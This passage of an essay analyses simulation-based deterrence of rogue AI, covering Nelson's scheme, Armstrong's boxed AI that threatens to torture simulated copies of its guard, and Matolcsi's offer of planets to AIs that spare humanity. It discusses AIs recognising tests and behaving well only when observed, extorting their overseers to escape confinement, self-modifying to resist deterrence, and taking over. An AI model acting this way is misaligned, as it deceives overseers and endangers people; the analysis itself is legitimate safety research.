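The rogue AI might also find a way to tell that it is not simulated. It could look for small errors in its surroundings, or work out that simulations this detailed would take more resources than its universe could plausibly provide. The usual answer is that a copy has nothing to compare its surroundings with, as with the keeper's copy and its wrongly coloured desk. The simulator could also edit the copy's memory whenever it became suspicious, though this would be difficult if the copy can rewrite its own memory.

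An AI could plausibly tell tests from reality. Several car manufacturers sold engines whose software recognised emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them. The engineers did this on purpose, but software that learned for itself how to tune an engine might have come to do the same with no intent to cheat. A rogue AI that could recognise Nelson's simulation would behave well in it and do as it liked outside.

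### The boxed AI

In Armstrong's story, the threat is made against a person, Dave, who is guarding an AI that is confined to a computer and communicates through a text screen. The AI has failed to talk him into releasing it, and he is about to leave. It then tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him. Each copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and go through everything he has experienced since. If a copy decides not to release the AI, the AI will torture it for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

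With a million copies and equal credence, he should be 99.9999 per cent sure that he is inside it.

Readers have proposed many ways for Dave to escape the threat, and several of them fail. Dave can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI says it *will* create copies if he refuses and is still waiting for his answer. The AI replays the conversation to every copy, so each copy hears the same sentence in the same tense. Nor is a simulated Dave's choice irrelevant because he has no power to release the AI, since his choice still determines whether he is tortured.

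A better objection is that the AI can't know enough about Dave to copy him, having only exchanged some text with him. A version of him assembled from a few minutes of conversation might choose quite differently. (Such a Dave would have an invented childhood and no way to discover this, so the objection is more useful to the original than to anyone wondering whether he is the original.)

Dave also has an advantage over the reservoir keeper, because the simulator's computer is in front of him. If the torture has not begun, the original Dave can switch off the machine and end all the copies. To carry out the threat, the AI would have to fit several billion years of experience into the seconds he takes to reach the switch. The AI could reply that it ran the copies before it spoke and has already tortured the ones who refused, so switching it off would not help them. Or it could commit to torturing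 them later, with the much greater computing power it would have if it got out some other way.

In Nelson's scheme, a friendly AI pressures a machine that wants a calculation. In Armstrong's story, the threatener may care about nobody, and the threat works because Dave cares about himself or his copies. A commenter pointed out that a friendly AI is also at a disadvantage, because it cares about simulated people. A hostile AI can extort concessions from it by threatening to torture them, but that threat doesn't work on a paperclip maximiser.

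### Taking the punishment

In 2010, a participant in a discussion of Nelson's scheme gave a reply that depends on what the agent values. She would respond to such a threat by inviting the simulator to go ahead with the torture. If she is the original, she reasoned, nobody can hurt her, and her copies will agree with her decision. If she is a copy, she can't affect the outer world anyway. She can also infer that her side is winning there, because nobody would try such a desperate trick otherwise, and she is willing to endure some pain for the part of the team that matters.

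The defiant keeper has outer-world utility. The copy does not resent the original for failing to rescue her, because they share a goal. The copy would have done the same in the original's place, and as far as she knows, she is the original.

Her inference that her side is winning is less secure. It fits Armstrong's story, where an AI that needs to threaten Dave is presumably still in its box. But in Nelson's scheme, he runs a copy only if the friendly AI has arrived and the rogue AI never existed, so a copy that infers it is being simulated should conclude that its side has already lost.

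Another participant asked why simulations should matter less, since a person running on a computer would be as real as anyone. The defender answered that she meant the strategic position of simulated people, not their worth. Whoever controls the outer world can edit or end any simulation in it, so an agent that wins inside a simulation but loses outside it has still lost. She compared this to someone who makes the bad mistake of enjoying a daydream while her body starves.

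The point about control is correct, but it does not settle how to respond to the threat. An instantiation-weighted keeper can agree that the copies depend entirely on the simulator's computer and still count 200 weeks of suffering on it. Their dependence gives her a reason to care who owns the computer, but no reason to ignore what happens to the people running on it. The defiant keeper can ignore their suffering only because her values already give it no weight.

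Someone else tried to extend the reply to people who do count their copies. He argued that even if the torture of a trillion copies would be worse than the death of humanity, it would not be worse if a trillion people had each chosen to go through it to save humanity. If the copies' suffering counts morally, he reasoned, so should their choices. This is appealing, since most people think that a volunteer's sacrifice differs from a victim's. But a copy who refuses to give in on these grounds is choosing torture for all the others as well as herself, and if she counts their suffering as she counts her own, she may not be willing to volunteer them. The argument helps only if each copy's suffering stops counting once she accepts it, and then either answer can justify itself. If all the copies accept the torture, none of their suffering counts and they were right to refuse, but if none of them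 accepts it, all of it counts and they are right to give in.

The defiant reply fails completely for the AI that Nelson had in mind, because its goal is a finite calculation, which a copy can really complete inside a simulation. If the AI is a copy, there is no rogue AI in the outer world to finish the calculation, so it gains nothing by letting Nelson switch it off before the calculation is done. The scheme is therefore limited to a narrow class of AIs, those whose goals can be achieved in a simulation, and it works much better if the goal can be fully satisfied. An AI that wants as much of something as possible may prefer a small chance at the whole outer universe to anything a simulator would give it.

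### Counting simulated outcomes for less

One participant tried to restate the defiant position as a discount, with figures he made up for the purpose. An agent believes there is an even chance that she is simulated. If she complies, she loses 10 if she is real and gains 10 if she is simulated. If she refuses, she gains 50 if she is real and loses 100 if she is simulated. Counting everything equally, complying is worth

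0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

so she complies. If she multiplies simulated gains and losses by 0.001, complying comes to about −5 and refusing to about 25, so she refuses. The answer changes at a discount factor of 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent who gave simulated suffering a little over half the weight of real suffering would still give in.

As before, the simulator can overcome a fixed discount by running more copies. If she gives equal credence to being each instance, 546 copies are enough here, compared with one without the discount. Another commenter said that a simulator can gain something in the outer world through such a threat, but not much, once she has allowed for the low probability that the threat is real.

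One proposal discounts simulated lives to a weight of 0.001. The man who suggested it was restating a colleague's view, but she called it a generous misinterpretation. She had meant to separate two kinds of benefit and had not proposed an exchange rate between them. He liked the discount because it resembles the way people value next year's money less than this year's, and the way two bargainers put their different gains on one scale. Those comparisons make it look less arbitrary, but anyone who uses a discount has to explain where the number comes from. If simulated lives count for less because someone may switch them off early, the payoffs already reflect the shorter life, and the discount counts it twice. If they count for less because simulated people may not be conscious, 0.001 is a credence, and a simulator could raise it by providing good evidence that they are. Only a discount that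 expresses a basic preference for the outer world would be unaffected by new evidence.

### Refusing as a policy

An agent who gives copies their full weight may still be able to protect them by being an agent that always refuses to give in to threats. One reader of Armstrong's story said he would press the reset button every time. An AI that could simulate him would foresee this and have no reason to threaten him.

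If Dave refuses such threats but still faces one, either the AI has misjudged him, in which case it probably doesn't have accurate copies of him, or he is in the simulation it is running to find out what he would do. An AI that predicts people by simulating them has to simulate a refuser at least once. After that, it gains nothing by torturing him, and it could use the computer to plan its next attempt instead. Dave can't check whether it has tortured anybody, so even an AI that wants to seem ruthless could falsely claim that it had.

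But some simulators might carry out the threat anyway. One might have committed itself to doing so, or have expected the agent to give in, or simply enjoy it. If that happens, refusing costs the instantiation-weighted keeper Nh and costs the outer-world keeper nothing. Let u be the probability that the simulator punishes the copies even though she is known to refuse. If a simulator is certain to threaten a keeper who would give in, the instantiation-weighted keeper does better by refusing when

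uNh < c

With the earlier figures of 200 copies, a harm of 1 to each and a loss of 100 to the farms, refusing is better if u is below one half. With a million copies, u has to be below 1 in 10,000, so a keeper who values copies would have to be very sure that the simulator was sensible. If giving in once would invite nine more demands of the same size, she can tolerate ten times the risk, because complying would then lead to a total loss of 1,000. The outer-world keeper can refuse whatever u is, so she doesn't need a theory about the simulator's motives or how well it predicts her.

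The AI could also take hostages by simulating many people who resemble the refuser but would not press reset, and threatening to torture them. He needn't worry much about being one of them, since he knows he would press it. But if he cares about them, the AI has leverage, and his reputation for refusing protects them only if he is known to refuse even when strangers are threatened.

The problem is harder if the simulator also precommits, meaning that it makes a decision in advance and will not revise it. The keeper precommits to refusing so that nobody gains by threatening her. A simulator could precommit to threatening everyone and punishing those who refuse, whatever they have precommitted to, so that nobody gains by refusing. If both keep their commitments, the copies suffer and the simulator has used its computing resources for nothing. The advantage seems to go to whoever commits first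 and makes sure the other side knows.

When the two never communicate, it isn't obvious which of them commits first. The simulator can find out the keeper's policy by running her, while she can only guess at its policy, and whether she tries to is partly her choice. She would be better off if the simulator couldn't commit itself, so it isn't clear why she should work out whether it has. One possible reason is that it has also committed itself to punishing anyone who doesn't check. But she would need some reason to believe in this commitment rather than its opposite, and she hasn't checked that either. Another participant was confident that the right policy was to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but he admitted that he didn't know how to derive it from any worked-out decision theory.

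An agent can also refuse because of its values, without any calculation about policies. Nelson's list in *Adam Elga on deterrence* includes an AI with an "anti-social" goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through punishments or rewards, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Neither threats nor promises can sway such an AI, so it would turn down a simulator that offered to complete the AI's calculation and asked only for good manners in return.

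People may refuse to surrender to such threats even when their own theories imply that they should. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but Nelson noticed that Elga never said whether he would do so in Dr. Evil's place. Nelson guessed that Elga's honest answer would be "No", but conceded that nobody could disprove this guess.

### Becoming unable to understand the threat

If being known to refuse is useful, an AI might go further and make itself unable to understand such threats. In 2010, a commenter argued that this defeats Nelson's scheme. The rogue AI could modify itself before it looks at the outside world and reads Nelson's promise. When the friendly AI later simulates it, the simulated AI would modify itself at the same early stage. The friendly AI would then see that the threat is useless, so the rogue AI would in effect have moved first, even though Nelson made his promise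 decades before it existed.

One reply is that the simulator may intend to switch off any copy that misbehaves, including one that has made itself unable to understand the threat. An AI that foresees this has to compare its prospects. Let Pb be its chance of completing the calculation if it ignores the demand and converts the Earth, and Pg its chance if it complies and calculates harmlessly. Pb is higher, since nobody will be left to interfere. Let Pn be the probability that it is not being simulated. An AI that can't understand the threat succeeds with probability Pb if it is the original and never succeeds if it is a copy. One that complies succeeds with probability Pg either way. Modifying itself therefore pays only if

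Pb × Pn > Pg

If Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.90, the agent is deterred unless Pn exceeds 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909. A chance of slightly more than 9 per cent of being simulated is therefore enough to deter it. The friendly AI that ran ten simulations in a future with a 1 per cent chance of occurring would just succeed, since it brought Pn down to 0.908.

A threat that demands less can work on an agent that is less confident it is in a simulation. Turchin wants a future AI to spend about a millionth of its resources on treating humanity well. For an AI that controls a galaxy, he calculates that this would be the energy of 100,000 stars, which would be ample for humanity. If giving up a millionth of its resources lowered the AI's chance of success by a millionth, it would comply if it thought the probability of being in a simulation that punished refusal was above one in a million.

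Turchin expects some AIs to ignore all offers that combine a tiny probability with a huge payoff, to protect themselves against blackmail. He replies that an AI that accepts Bostrom's simulation argument should put its chance of being simulated above one half, and perhaps above 99 per cent, so the probability here is not tiny. But the AI, like the reservoir keeper, would still need a reason to think that its simulator wants anything from it. Turchin thinks that publishing his message improves humanity's chances of survival by something like 1 per cent.

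An AI's gain from modifying itself also depends on how many simulators would still punish it. Suppose that Pn, its chance of being the original, would be 0.8 if all of them did. If only half would run an AI that can't understand the threat, that chance rises to 8/9, and ignoring the demand gives the AI a success rate of 0.88, which is still worse than 0.90. If only a third would, the chance is 12/13 and the success rate is 0.91, so the AI should modify itself. If none would, it can be certain that it is the original.

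These success rates are averages over the instances that exist, which is a strange thing for Nelson's AI to care about, since it wants the calculation done. Suppose no simulator would run an AI that can't understand the threat, and the rogue future has a probability of 0.8 and the friendly one 0.2. If the AI modifies itself so that it can't understand the threat, the calculation gets done with a probability of 0.99 in the rogue future. In the friendly future nobody runs the AI, so the calculation doesn't get done. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. If the AI remains able to understand the offer and complies, the probability is 0.90 in both futures. An updateless AI that wants the calculation done in whichever future is actual should therefore not modify itself, because in the friendly future the calculation can only get done if the simulator runs it. The friendly AI doesn't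 even need to promise to punish the modification.

A threat of torture is different. If the reservoir keeper could make herself unable to understand threats, and the simulator then gave up, she would lose only the ability to accept promises, while her copies would be spared and the farms would keep their water.

Even without modifying itself, an AI might never consider that it could be simulated. Nelson thought that its builders, who believe they live in an unsimulated world, might program it to believe the same, or that an evolved AI might treat everything as real because doing so had been useful. He calls such an AI irrational, in the sense that AIs in its situation would on average achieve their goals better if they took the possibility seriously. The 2010 calculation likewise led its author to conclude that nobody should build an AI that rejects the simulation argument. Both are right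 about the AI that wants a calculation. But if an AI has outer-world utility and its copies have no influence outside, its best policy is to act as if it were not simulated, and it could do so while fully accepting the simulation argument.

### What "left alone" means to someone who counts copies

A defender of Nelson's scheme pointed out that self-modification is certain to defeat it only if every AI makes itself ignore all threats and every deterrent simulation counts as a threat. The second condition is hard to assess for an agent with instantiation-weighted utility, because running her copies changes her total or average utility before anyone makes a threat.

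Suppose a keeper cares only about herself and her copies. Her life is worth 10, or 5 if she opens the sluice. The simulator runs nine copies of her. A copy's life is worth 3, or 2 if the simulator punishes it for leaving its sluice shut.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 10 | 10 |
| Nine copies, all instances refuse | 28 | 2.8 |
| Nine copies, all instances comply | 32 | 3.2 |
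| Nine copies, no demand | 37 | 3.7 |

Once the copies exist and the simulator has made its demand, complying is better than refusing on either measure. Whether the demand is a threat or a promise depends on how each result compares with the first row, in which the simulator runs no copies. A keeper who adds is better off than in that row even if she refuses, so she faces no threat. She is better off still if she complies, so she has received a promise. A keeper who averages is worse off than in that row if she refuses, so she faces a threat, and complying is not good enough to count as a promise. If both keepers refuse threats and accept promises, the one who adds opens her sluice and the one who averages leaves hers shut, though the simulator has treated them identically.

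Being known to refuse also helps the averaging keeper but hurts the adding keeper. If the simulator foresees refusal and runs no copies, both stay at 10. With the copies, the averaging keeper would have fallen to 3.2 and the adding keeper would have risen to 32.

Comparing with the last row changes the result again. If the simulator would have run the copies anyway, perhaps for research, both keepers are worse off than if it had made no demand, whether they refuse or comply, so it has threatened both. An outer-world keeper never has to choose between these rows, since the first and last are the same to her if the computer's use of power and space doesn't affect anything she values.

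Which row applies depends on what the simulator would have done with an agent it couldn't influence, and therefore on its motives. One commenter imagines an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop for good in return for something. If the AI started the torture to extort a concession, an updateless agent should refuse, because a policy of giving in would give the AI a reason to start. If it started because it enjoys torture, the agent should accept, since both sides gain from the bargain and the torture would have happened anyway. The beings suffer equally in both cases. Dave could at least ask the AI about its reasons, but the reservoir keeper has received no message and would have to infer everything, including the motive.

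A simulator may also begin the torture because it wrongly expects the keeper to give in. Her policy of refusing was meant to prevent this, and although it has failed, she still has to follow it if she wants the next simulator to believe that she will refuse.

Commenters on Armstrong's story debated whether anyone could threaten a paperclip maximiser by making paperclips and then melting them, a comic version of the baseline problem. One side said no, because the maximiser ends up where it started. An outraged commenter, writing as a paperclip maximiser, compared this to telling people not to worry about babies bred for experiments because the babies would not otherwise have existed. A third suggested that the answer depends on how the maximiser counts. If it cares about the number of paperclips at the end of the universe, it may not mind the melting, since it can reuse the metal. If it cares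 about how long each paperclip exists, even a paperclip that is soon melted is a gain. Such a maximiser might feign panic and make a small concession, hoping that the blackmailer would return with a billion times as many. The keeper who adds up experiences resembles this second maximiser, because a good week that a copy has already had stays in her total after the simulator switches the copy off.

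## Promises made through simulation

Rolf Nelson's promise to let a rogue AI finish its calculation gives nothing to an AI that has outer-world utility and doesn't care about calculations. Whoever simulates such an AI has to reward it outside the simulation. David Matolcsi describes such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Despite the title, he says the offer involves no trick, because people in futures that go well would reward the AI for sparing people in futures that go badly.

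Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses a forerunner of this idea called "anthropic capture", the possibility that an AI will restrain itself because it thinks it may be in a simulation. Matolcsi's proposal adds who would run the simulations, what they would want and what they would offer in return.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it should spend a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much cleverer. If computers can't produce such convincing simulations, his fallback is to let life evolve on physical planets under a false sky, while tiny robots monitor it.

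In some of these simulated societies, a rogue AI takes over. The deal then runs as follows:

1. The AI secures its position and stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leaves the humans unharmed.
2. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to keep them from wiping themselves out.
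3. The simulators check that the change will last and will bind any successor the AI builds.
4. They reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the outer world, which it may use as it likes as long as it tortures nobody.

If the AI harms the humans instead, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on. They do the same if it starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code.

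This last rule matters because an AI that filled whole galaxies would grow more confident that it was the original, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much. By then the restriction would already be in its code, so an original that had accepted the deal would still leave Earth alone and take the rest of the universe.

Take a paperclip maximiser that counts only paperclips in the outer world. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if it is the original and earns it ten if it is a copy. The copies and the original exist in different possible worlds, so the AI should comply when qNx > (1 − q)c, as the reservoir keeper with outer-world utility did. With one copy and values measured in planets, this becomes

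10q > 1 − q

The AI breaks even at q = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At q = 0.2, it expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8, so it spares the humans.

Matolcsi proposes rough terms. He would subtract from the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept their minds running in a virtual world. The AI could earn up to ten more by improving life on Earth. It would have to infer terms like these, but he considers this an ordinary prediction problem, much like working out during training what its trainers would reward. He published the proposal mainly so that a future AI could find it and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers.

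### One copy or a million

Like the keeper who was offered irrigation, the paperclip maximiser cares only about the total payment, so it values ten planets for each of a million copies the same as ten million planets for one copy. Nate Soares, a critic of such schemes, likewise said in the discussion that an AI that cares about the outer world doesn't care how many of its instances are simulated. Another commenter called the millions of simulations a distraction from what is really a trade. If the simulators could predict the AI's choice without running it, they could pay it without creating any copies.

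Matolcsi agrees with the arithmetic, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will necessarily reason this way. It might ignore a small chance of an enormous reward, yet respond to the thought that it is probably in a simulation. Suppose q is 0.001 and the AI ignores any possibility it considers less than 1 per cent likely. It would ignore an offer of ten million planets to one copy. If the simulators ran a million copies and offered each of them ten planets, an AI that accepts the self-indication assumption would be 99.9 per cent sure that it was a copy, and it would comply. The simulators would give away the same number of planets in both cases, and he expects the extra computing to take few resources by comparison.

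Dividing the payment could also lead some AIs to refuse. Suppose an AI keeps the odds of the two worlds the same however many copies there are, and counts only one payment as a result of its choice. It compares qx with (1 − q)c. It would accept an offer of ten million planets to a single copy, because 10,000 is more than 0.999, but refuse an offer of ten planets to each of a million copies, because 0.01 is less. With these figures, the simulators could persuade both AIs by running a hundred copies and giving each 100,000 planets. The first AI would then have a credence of about 9 per cent in being a copy, and the second would accept because 100 is more than 0.999.

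### An AI that wants to survive

The number of copies matters more directly to an AI that wants only its own instance to go on running. Suppose q is 0.1 and each simulator runs 1,000 copies. Every 1,000 possible worlds then contain 100,000 copies and 900 originals, so an AI that accepts the self-indication assumption is 99 per cent sure that it is simulated. If each simulator ran only one copy, the AI would be 10 per cent sure.

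Survival is a goal that can be fully met, so an AI that wants to survive loses little by giving up the universe, and Matolcsi would ask it for much more than one planet. To be sure of surviving in the simulators' world, it would have to build a successor that would be friendly to humanity and protect the original AI, and then hand power to that successor. If the AI only spared the humans, the simulators would toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off. If it harmed the humans unnecessarily, it would have at most a 25 per cent chance of survival. Matolcsi would offer similar terms to an AI with a large but finite task.

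Suppose an original that keeps power has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and one that hands over power has a 90 per cent chance because its successor might fail to protect it. With q = 0.1, the AI's overall chances are:

| What the AI does | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the humans | 91.6% | 25.7% |
| Spares the humans and keeps power | 94.1% | 50.4% |
| Hands power to a friendly successor | 91.0% | 99.9% |

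With one copy, the AI does best by sparing the humans and keeping the universe, but with 1,000 copies it does best by giving the universe away.

These rewards could encourage an AI to take over, since only an AI with power can give it back. To avoid this, Matolcsi would also reward a capable AI that chose not to scheme and let its training change its values. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before the change, revive it in the outer world and treat it at least as well as one that had taken over and then surrendered.

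He gives even uncooperative AIs a chance of survival because he wants every AI to benefit from having been created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer doesn't count as a threat. Soares argued that an AI that weights experiences by the number of instances having them would still regard the offer as a threat and ignore it. His reasoning was that the offer leaves such an AI worse off than if it had never been made, and that nobody would have made it to an AI that was sure to refuse.

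Whether he is right depends on how the AI counts its instances, as with the keepers who average and add. If it refuses to cooperate with the simulators of 1,000 copies, its instances' average chance of survival is 25.7 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if there were no copies, so an AI that averages faces a threat. For an AI that adds up surviving instances, the offer is only a promise, because a quarter of the copies survive even if it refuses.

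### Real planets and simulated rewards

The simulators can ensure an AI's survival by running its program on a small computer, or hold its reward signal at its maximum, without giving up any planets. The AI can have either inside the simulation. But an AI that wants paperclips in the outer world needs actual planets, which the simulators then can't use for anything else.

An AI that is promised planets also has to decide before it can see them. Even after the simulators reveal themselves and show it ten planets, it can't be sure they are real, because anyone who could fake its first world could fake these too. An AI that wants to survive can't check the promise in advance either, but it finds out as time passes that it is still running.

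The paperclip maximiser therefore has to estimate whether the simulators would really pay. If p is the probability that they would, it complies when

qpNx > (1 − q)c

One commenter thought that a young AI would put this probability at about one half. This raises the break-even value of q from 1/11 to 1/6 with one copy and ten planets. Promising twenty planets would bring it back to 1/11, unless the AI found the larger promise harder to believe.

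The simulators might not want to give some AIs the reward they prefer, for example if an AI planned to do something terrible with its ten planets. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute that both sides could accept, so an AI that loved fox-hunting might get thirty planets if it agreed to hunt only robot foxes that felt nothing. If no compromise is possible, the AI can foresee this and has no reason to spare anyone.

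Some AIs could also infer from Matolcsi's ethical limits that they are not simulated. He wants everyone the simulators create to end up glad to have existed. The simulated humans could perhaps be unconscious, or volunteers from outside could play them, but the AI has to be as conscious as the original would be, because otherwise a conscious AI would know that it was the original. Matolcsi would therefore not simulate an AI that is constantly miserable and can never become glad that it exists. If such an AI knew his rule, it could conclude that it was the original and ignore the offer. He would rather leave this gap in the scheme than break the rule.

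### Are the successful futures too rare?

Matolcsi was partly answering Soares, who had argued that clever decision theory would not save humanity from a rogue AI. Soares rejected a plan to ask the AI for half the universe, use that half to simulate the AI, and reward the copies with 1 per cent of the universe. The AI gets the whole universe if it refuses and 51 per cent if it complies, so it refuses. In Matolcsi's proposal, the reward comes from a different future, in which humanity never lost the universe.

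Soares replied that such futures might be too rare to secure anything by trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the present divides into many real branches. A person might think that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of success without believing that 20 per cent of the branches succeed. She might be unsure how hard it is to build a friendly AI, even though the difficulty is the same in every branch. Soares suspected that success or failure was already settled in nearly all of them. If humanity would need 75 quantum coin tosses to land the right way, only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches would succeed, or about one in 4 × 10²². He estimated that, if the AI values all matter equally, the survivors would struggle to secure even one star for everyone else by trading away everything they had.

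Matolcsi saw no reason to start the count from the present. A civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago might have had the same worries about AI and could make the same offer. He also thought Soares's figure was hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. Tiny chance events determine which child a couple conceives. If quantum chance over the past fifty years could change humanity's prospects by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, it could hardly matter whether any particular person born in that time existed. Soares would then do more good by buying bed nets against malaria than by working on AI safety.

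Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, put numbers on this. Suppose Soares is 35, and the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. That difference is about four trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵. Chance events in just the past ten years could also have decided whether he lost a week's work to illness. If his career lasts 20 years, a week of his work lowers the chance of takeover by about one in ten trillion, which is still billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

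Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could well be enough if they began fifty years ago. He had been thinking mainly of branches that separate very late, when people can already hear the AI's factories approaching. After a later split, the survivors are more like the people who died and may be more willing to save them, but there are fewer survivors. An earlier split leaves more survivors, but they have far more doomed populations to rescue. The replies seem to refute 2⁻⁷⁵ as a general estimate, though this trade-off still limits what any one population can expect.

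Greenblatt also suggested that civilisations could insure each other before they knew how they would fare. He argued that even if friendly AI is very hard to build, more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours should succeed, and they could cover the losses of the rest. Soares compared this to letting a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking.

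In Soares's summary of the scheme, each successful civilisation spends a millionth of its resources, one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and the rogue AIs deliver only a thousandth of what they receive. Each failed civilisation then gets a trillionth of its universe, which on his earlier figure would still be tens of billions of stars. But he thought the failures might be too correlated for the scheme to work, and that other buyers might outbid it. Alien rescuers might also give humans something quite different from what humans would choose.

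His last objection here concerned which AI to simulate. One rogue AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which had killed the people in other branches. Sampling AIs at random seems to solve this, as it did for Nelson, because an AI with rare goals is rare both inside and outside simulations. Soares replied that an AI that merely looks plausible to a simulator may be nothing like the ones that physics produces. He compared the problem to gas that has spread through a room from one corner. A plausible arrangement of the particles is easy to invent, but almost none of the invented arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If simulators invent AIs this way, any particular AI should think it much more likely that it is real.

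Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would agree with him. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the survivors could wait until an alien species in their territory was about to launch a rogue AI, and then use that AI as their sample.

### The cost of delay

An AI could lose much more than one planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to start spreading through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it. Starting elsewhere would take longer, and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay means losing three galaxies, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Three galaxies can contain hundreds of billions of stars, so ten planets would not come close to making up for the loss.

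An AI might also lose territory to aliens expanding towards it. Any such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have conquered Earth. Allowing for them, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources. He thinks people could spare one part in ten million for an AI that cares about this loss, which restores the ratio of ten to one and a break-even q of 1/11. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people's shares would match the loss, and 800 people's shares would cover what the AI is given.

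The AI might lose nothing from the delay if it needed the time anyway, for example to make sure it could control the probes it sent out. It could also build its factories on Mars. But as one commenter pointed out, leaving humans alive gives them more time to build a rival AI, and losing a year matters less to an AI than losing the universe.

The same problem arises during the takeover. If using weapons of mass destruction raised an original's chance of winning by one in a thousand, using them would be worth a thousandth of the universe to it, which is 10,000 times the payment of one part in ten million. Matolcsi accepts that his offer wouldn't prevent such killing. It would only discourage an AI from killing people when it had little to gain.

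### Promising now to pay later

By the time humanity could hand over any planets, it would no longer be in danger, and Matolcsi worries that he might no longer want to give them up. At present he fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice to prevent that. In a million years, he might be a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing and thinks it wasteful to give away ten planets to save one. He therefore wants to commit now to giving up the planets.

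Buck Shlegeris advised him to promise only to think carefully about the argument once the danger had passed. Shlegeris thought acausal trade might be too frightening for strong commitments. Wei Dai doubted that such a commitment was even possible, because nothing anyone does today could bind people in that distant future. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore.

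Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million of the fortune on action figures. Wei Dai answered that rich adults can be generous with such a small fraction because extra money is worth less to them the more they have, but future utilitarians might value the last planet as much as the first. This seems right about utilitarians, but the scheme could work without everyone's consent if a minority controlled their own resources and still cared about the promise.

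Matolcsi later made a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was and argue for the scheme, spending a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, provided that no new objection has appeared and the scheme requires only a small fraction of the universe. He also came to describe the plan as insurance between young civilisations that don't yet know how likely they are to succeed or how large their universes are compared with others. Those that succeed and turn out to have relatively large universes would provide for the rest.

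A non-binding promise can still influence an AI if the promised reward is large enough. Suppose q is 0.1, sparing humanity means giving up one planet, and the promised rewards total 10,000 planets. The AI should comply if it thinks there is even a one in a thousand chance that the simulators will keep their promise.

But the AI must choose early in its development, when it may be bad at predicting what a distant civilisation will do. If its prediction doesn't depend on whether people really would keep their promise, they gain nothing by being willing to keep it. They might still keep it because they thought they ought to, and the AI would have to guess how common such people are.

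One commenter suggested that friendly AIs could simulate many possible worlds, find the people about to be killed and bring them to live in the survivors' world. Payers who count every instance equally might see this as a simpler option that is as good as paying a rogue AI to spare those people, and it wouldn't require giving away any planets. Matolcsi's scheme makes more sense for payers who want people in the failed futures to go on living in their own outer world.

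### Caring only about the actual world

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, the failed futures are as real as the successful one, and keeping the promise saves people who exist. But if only one future becomes actual, nobody is left to save by the time humanity can keep the promise. Keeping it then makes sense only for someone who cares about what would have happened in worlds that never came about, or who follows an updateless policy.

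In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Anthony DiGiovanni said that he intrinsically cares only about the real world and would be wrong to pretend otherwise. He asked Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, why anyone would stick to an updateless policy once it no longer benefited them. Wei Dai replied that he no longer fully endorses the theory, though he knows of no better one. If he followed it in future, he said, it would be because he thought it right at the time, not because he had committed to it earlier.

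A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. In the desert, he wants to be someone who will pay, but by the time he reaches the cash machine he is already safe, and paying only costs him money. DiGiovanni holds that he is then better off keeping it. The hitchhiker's incentives have changed because he has learned where he is.

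Wei Dai found this puzzling for someone who cares about a single real world. The man at the cash machine knows more about that world than he did in the desert, so it is odd that his earlier self should want to overrule his later one. This wish would make more sense if his values kept changing so that he cared only about the worlds he might still be in, but Wei Dai thought this was a strange way for an altruist to care about others.

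A rogue AI that cares only about the actual world can still accept Matolcsi's offer, because it doesn't know which world is actual when it decides. If it is a copy, the ten planets are in the actual world. It therefore rewrites its code when q is above 1/11, and the restriction still holds if it later discovers that it is the original. The same AI would refuse if it knew from the start that it was the original, since it would lose one planet and gain nothing in the only world it cares about. An updateless AI that gave weight to both worlds would spare the humans even with that knowledge.

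Like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, the successful humans know they have survived before they have to hand anything over, and unlike the AI, they haven't altered themselves to make sure they keep the deal. If they care only about the actual world, and it contains no other branches, they have no reason to hand over the planets unless they value keeping their word. An AI that foresees this puts p close to zero and ignores the offer, however many planets they promise. The deal can therefore work when the AI cares only about the actual world, but probably not when the humans do.

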